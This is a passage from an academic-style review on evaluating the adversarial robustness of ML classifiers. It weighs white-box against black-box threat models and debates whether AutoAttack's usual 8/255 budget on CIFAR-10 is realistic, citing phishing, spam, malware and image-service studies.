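The main argument for assuming a white-box attacker is that robustness to this attacker implies robustness to weaker ones. A black-box claim has to be tested again whenever the weights leak or someone trains a better surrogate. The argument holds only if the white-box test is thorough, as the failures of the models with masked gradients showed.

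Apruzzese and colleagues object that this attacker barely resembles the people who attack real systems. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used simple, decades-old tricks.

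Another of their cases is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. An attacker has to get past every layer and may receive no immediate response to learn from. They also describe a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, in which the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work.

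*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to network intrusion detection. Outsiders don't have access to a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it. The features they would need to change also depend on one another. The paper concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks impose a large burden for little benefit in this field.

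The evidence about real attackers has gaps. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for research on detecting this after an attack. The phishing sample also contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. This excluded any page that the detector confidently misclassified, which could include strong adversarial examples.

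A white-box test also doesn't assume that attackers will compute gradients. Gradients help the evaluator find errors efficiently, but an attacker may find the same errors by other means. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this argument after using a gradient-guided attack. An attacker without gradients could follow the same strategy less efficiently by trying random changes and keeping the best. How much longer that takes depends on the system, and a query limit might prevent it.

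Researchers disagree about how well black-box attacks work on real services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) found them less effective against cloud services than earlier papers had suggested, and attributed the difference to common evaluation mistakes. But the label-only attack by Liu and colleagues fooled two commercial image-labeling services on every test image, even though the services' weights were secret.

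White-box is the better default for a claim about a model, because its weights may not stay secret for as long as the model is in use. The objection by Apruzzese and colleagues is stronger for a claim about a deployed service. The threat model should then describe the whole system and an attacker who might really target it, and they are right that a defense against attackers with limited knowledge can be worth having. The service's owner should still report the white-box figure as well, so that customers know how robust the model would be if its weights leaked.

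### Whether the usual budget is realistic

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that AutoAttack perturbations at 8/255 change images so heavily that even a simple detector would catch them. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, and passes the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier. They call the version that uses only the image "black-box" and the version that also uses the network's internal activations "white-box", so here the labels describe the defender's access.

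Lorenz and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and counted the adversarial images that both fooled it and escaped detection. With the image-only detector and a random-forest classifier, the share was 0% for AutoAttack and 53.33% for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. AutoAttack's share was 11% on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on tiny images may not apply to practical systems.

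The comparison doesn't show that AutoAttack is a poor test of robust accuracy, because AutoAttack is designed to find any error within the budget, not to evade detection. The attacks in this experiment ignored the detector, so they represent the kind of zero-knowledge attacker that Carlini and colleagues reject. If a system includes a detector, the evaluator should add it to the threat model and attack the classifier and detector together.

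The network was also undefended, so the tiny changes DeepFool made were enough to fool it, while AutoAttack could use the whole 8/255. With smaller budgets, Lorenz and colleagues still found AutoAttack easier to detect than other attacks, but they didn't test models trained to be robust, which only larger changes can fool. The detector's reported scores also imply that it flagged about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, if the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones. That would be far too many false alarms for a service that attackers rarely target.

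Lorenz and colleagues also suggest that AutoAttack pushes images beyond reasonable class boundaries. A later human study by Bartoldson and colleagues only partly supports this, since people still recognized about 90% of AutoAttack's images at ε = 8/255. The criticism is still a good reason to justify ε for each application, especially with larger images, instead of copying it from CIFAR-10.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites Lorenz and colleagues as one reason for using two simpler gradient attacks in its main results. Its other reason is that AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Weaker attacks spread the scores out, but they may also give high scores to models that are harder to attack without being more robust. Running AutoAttack at a smaller ε would also spread the scores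 out, and those scores would still estimate robust accuracy at a stated budget.
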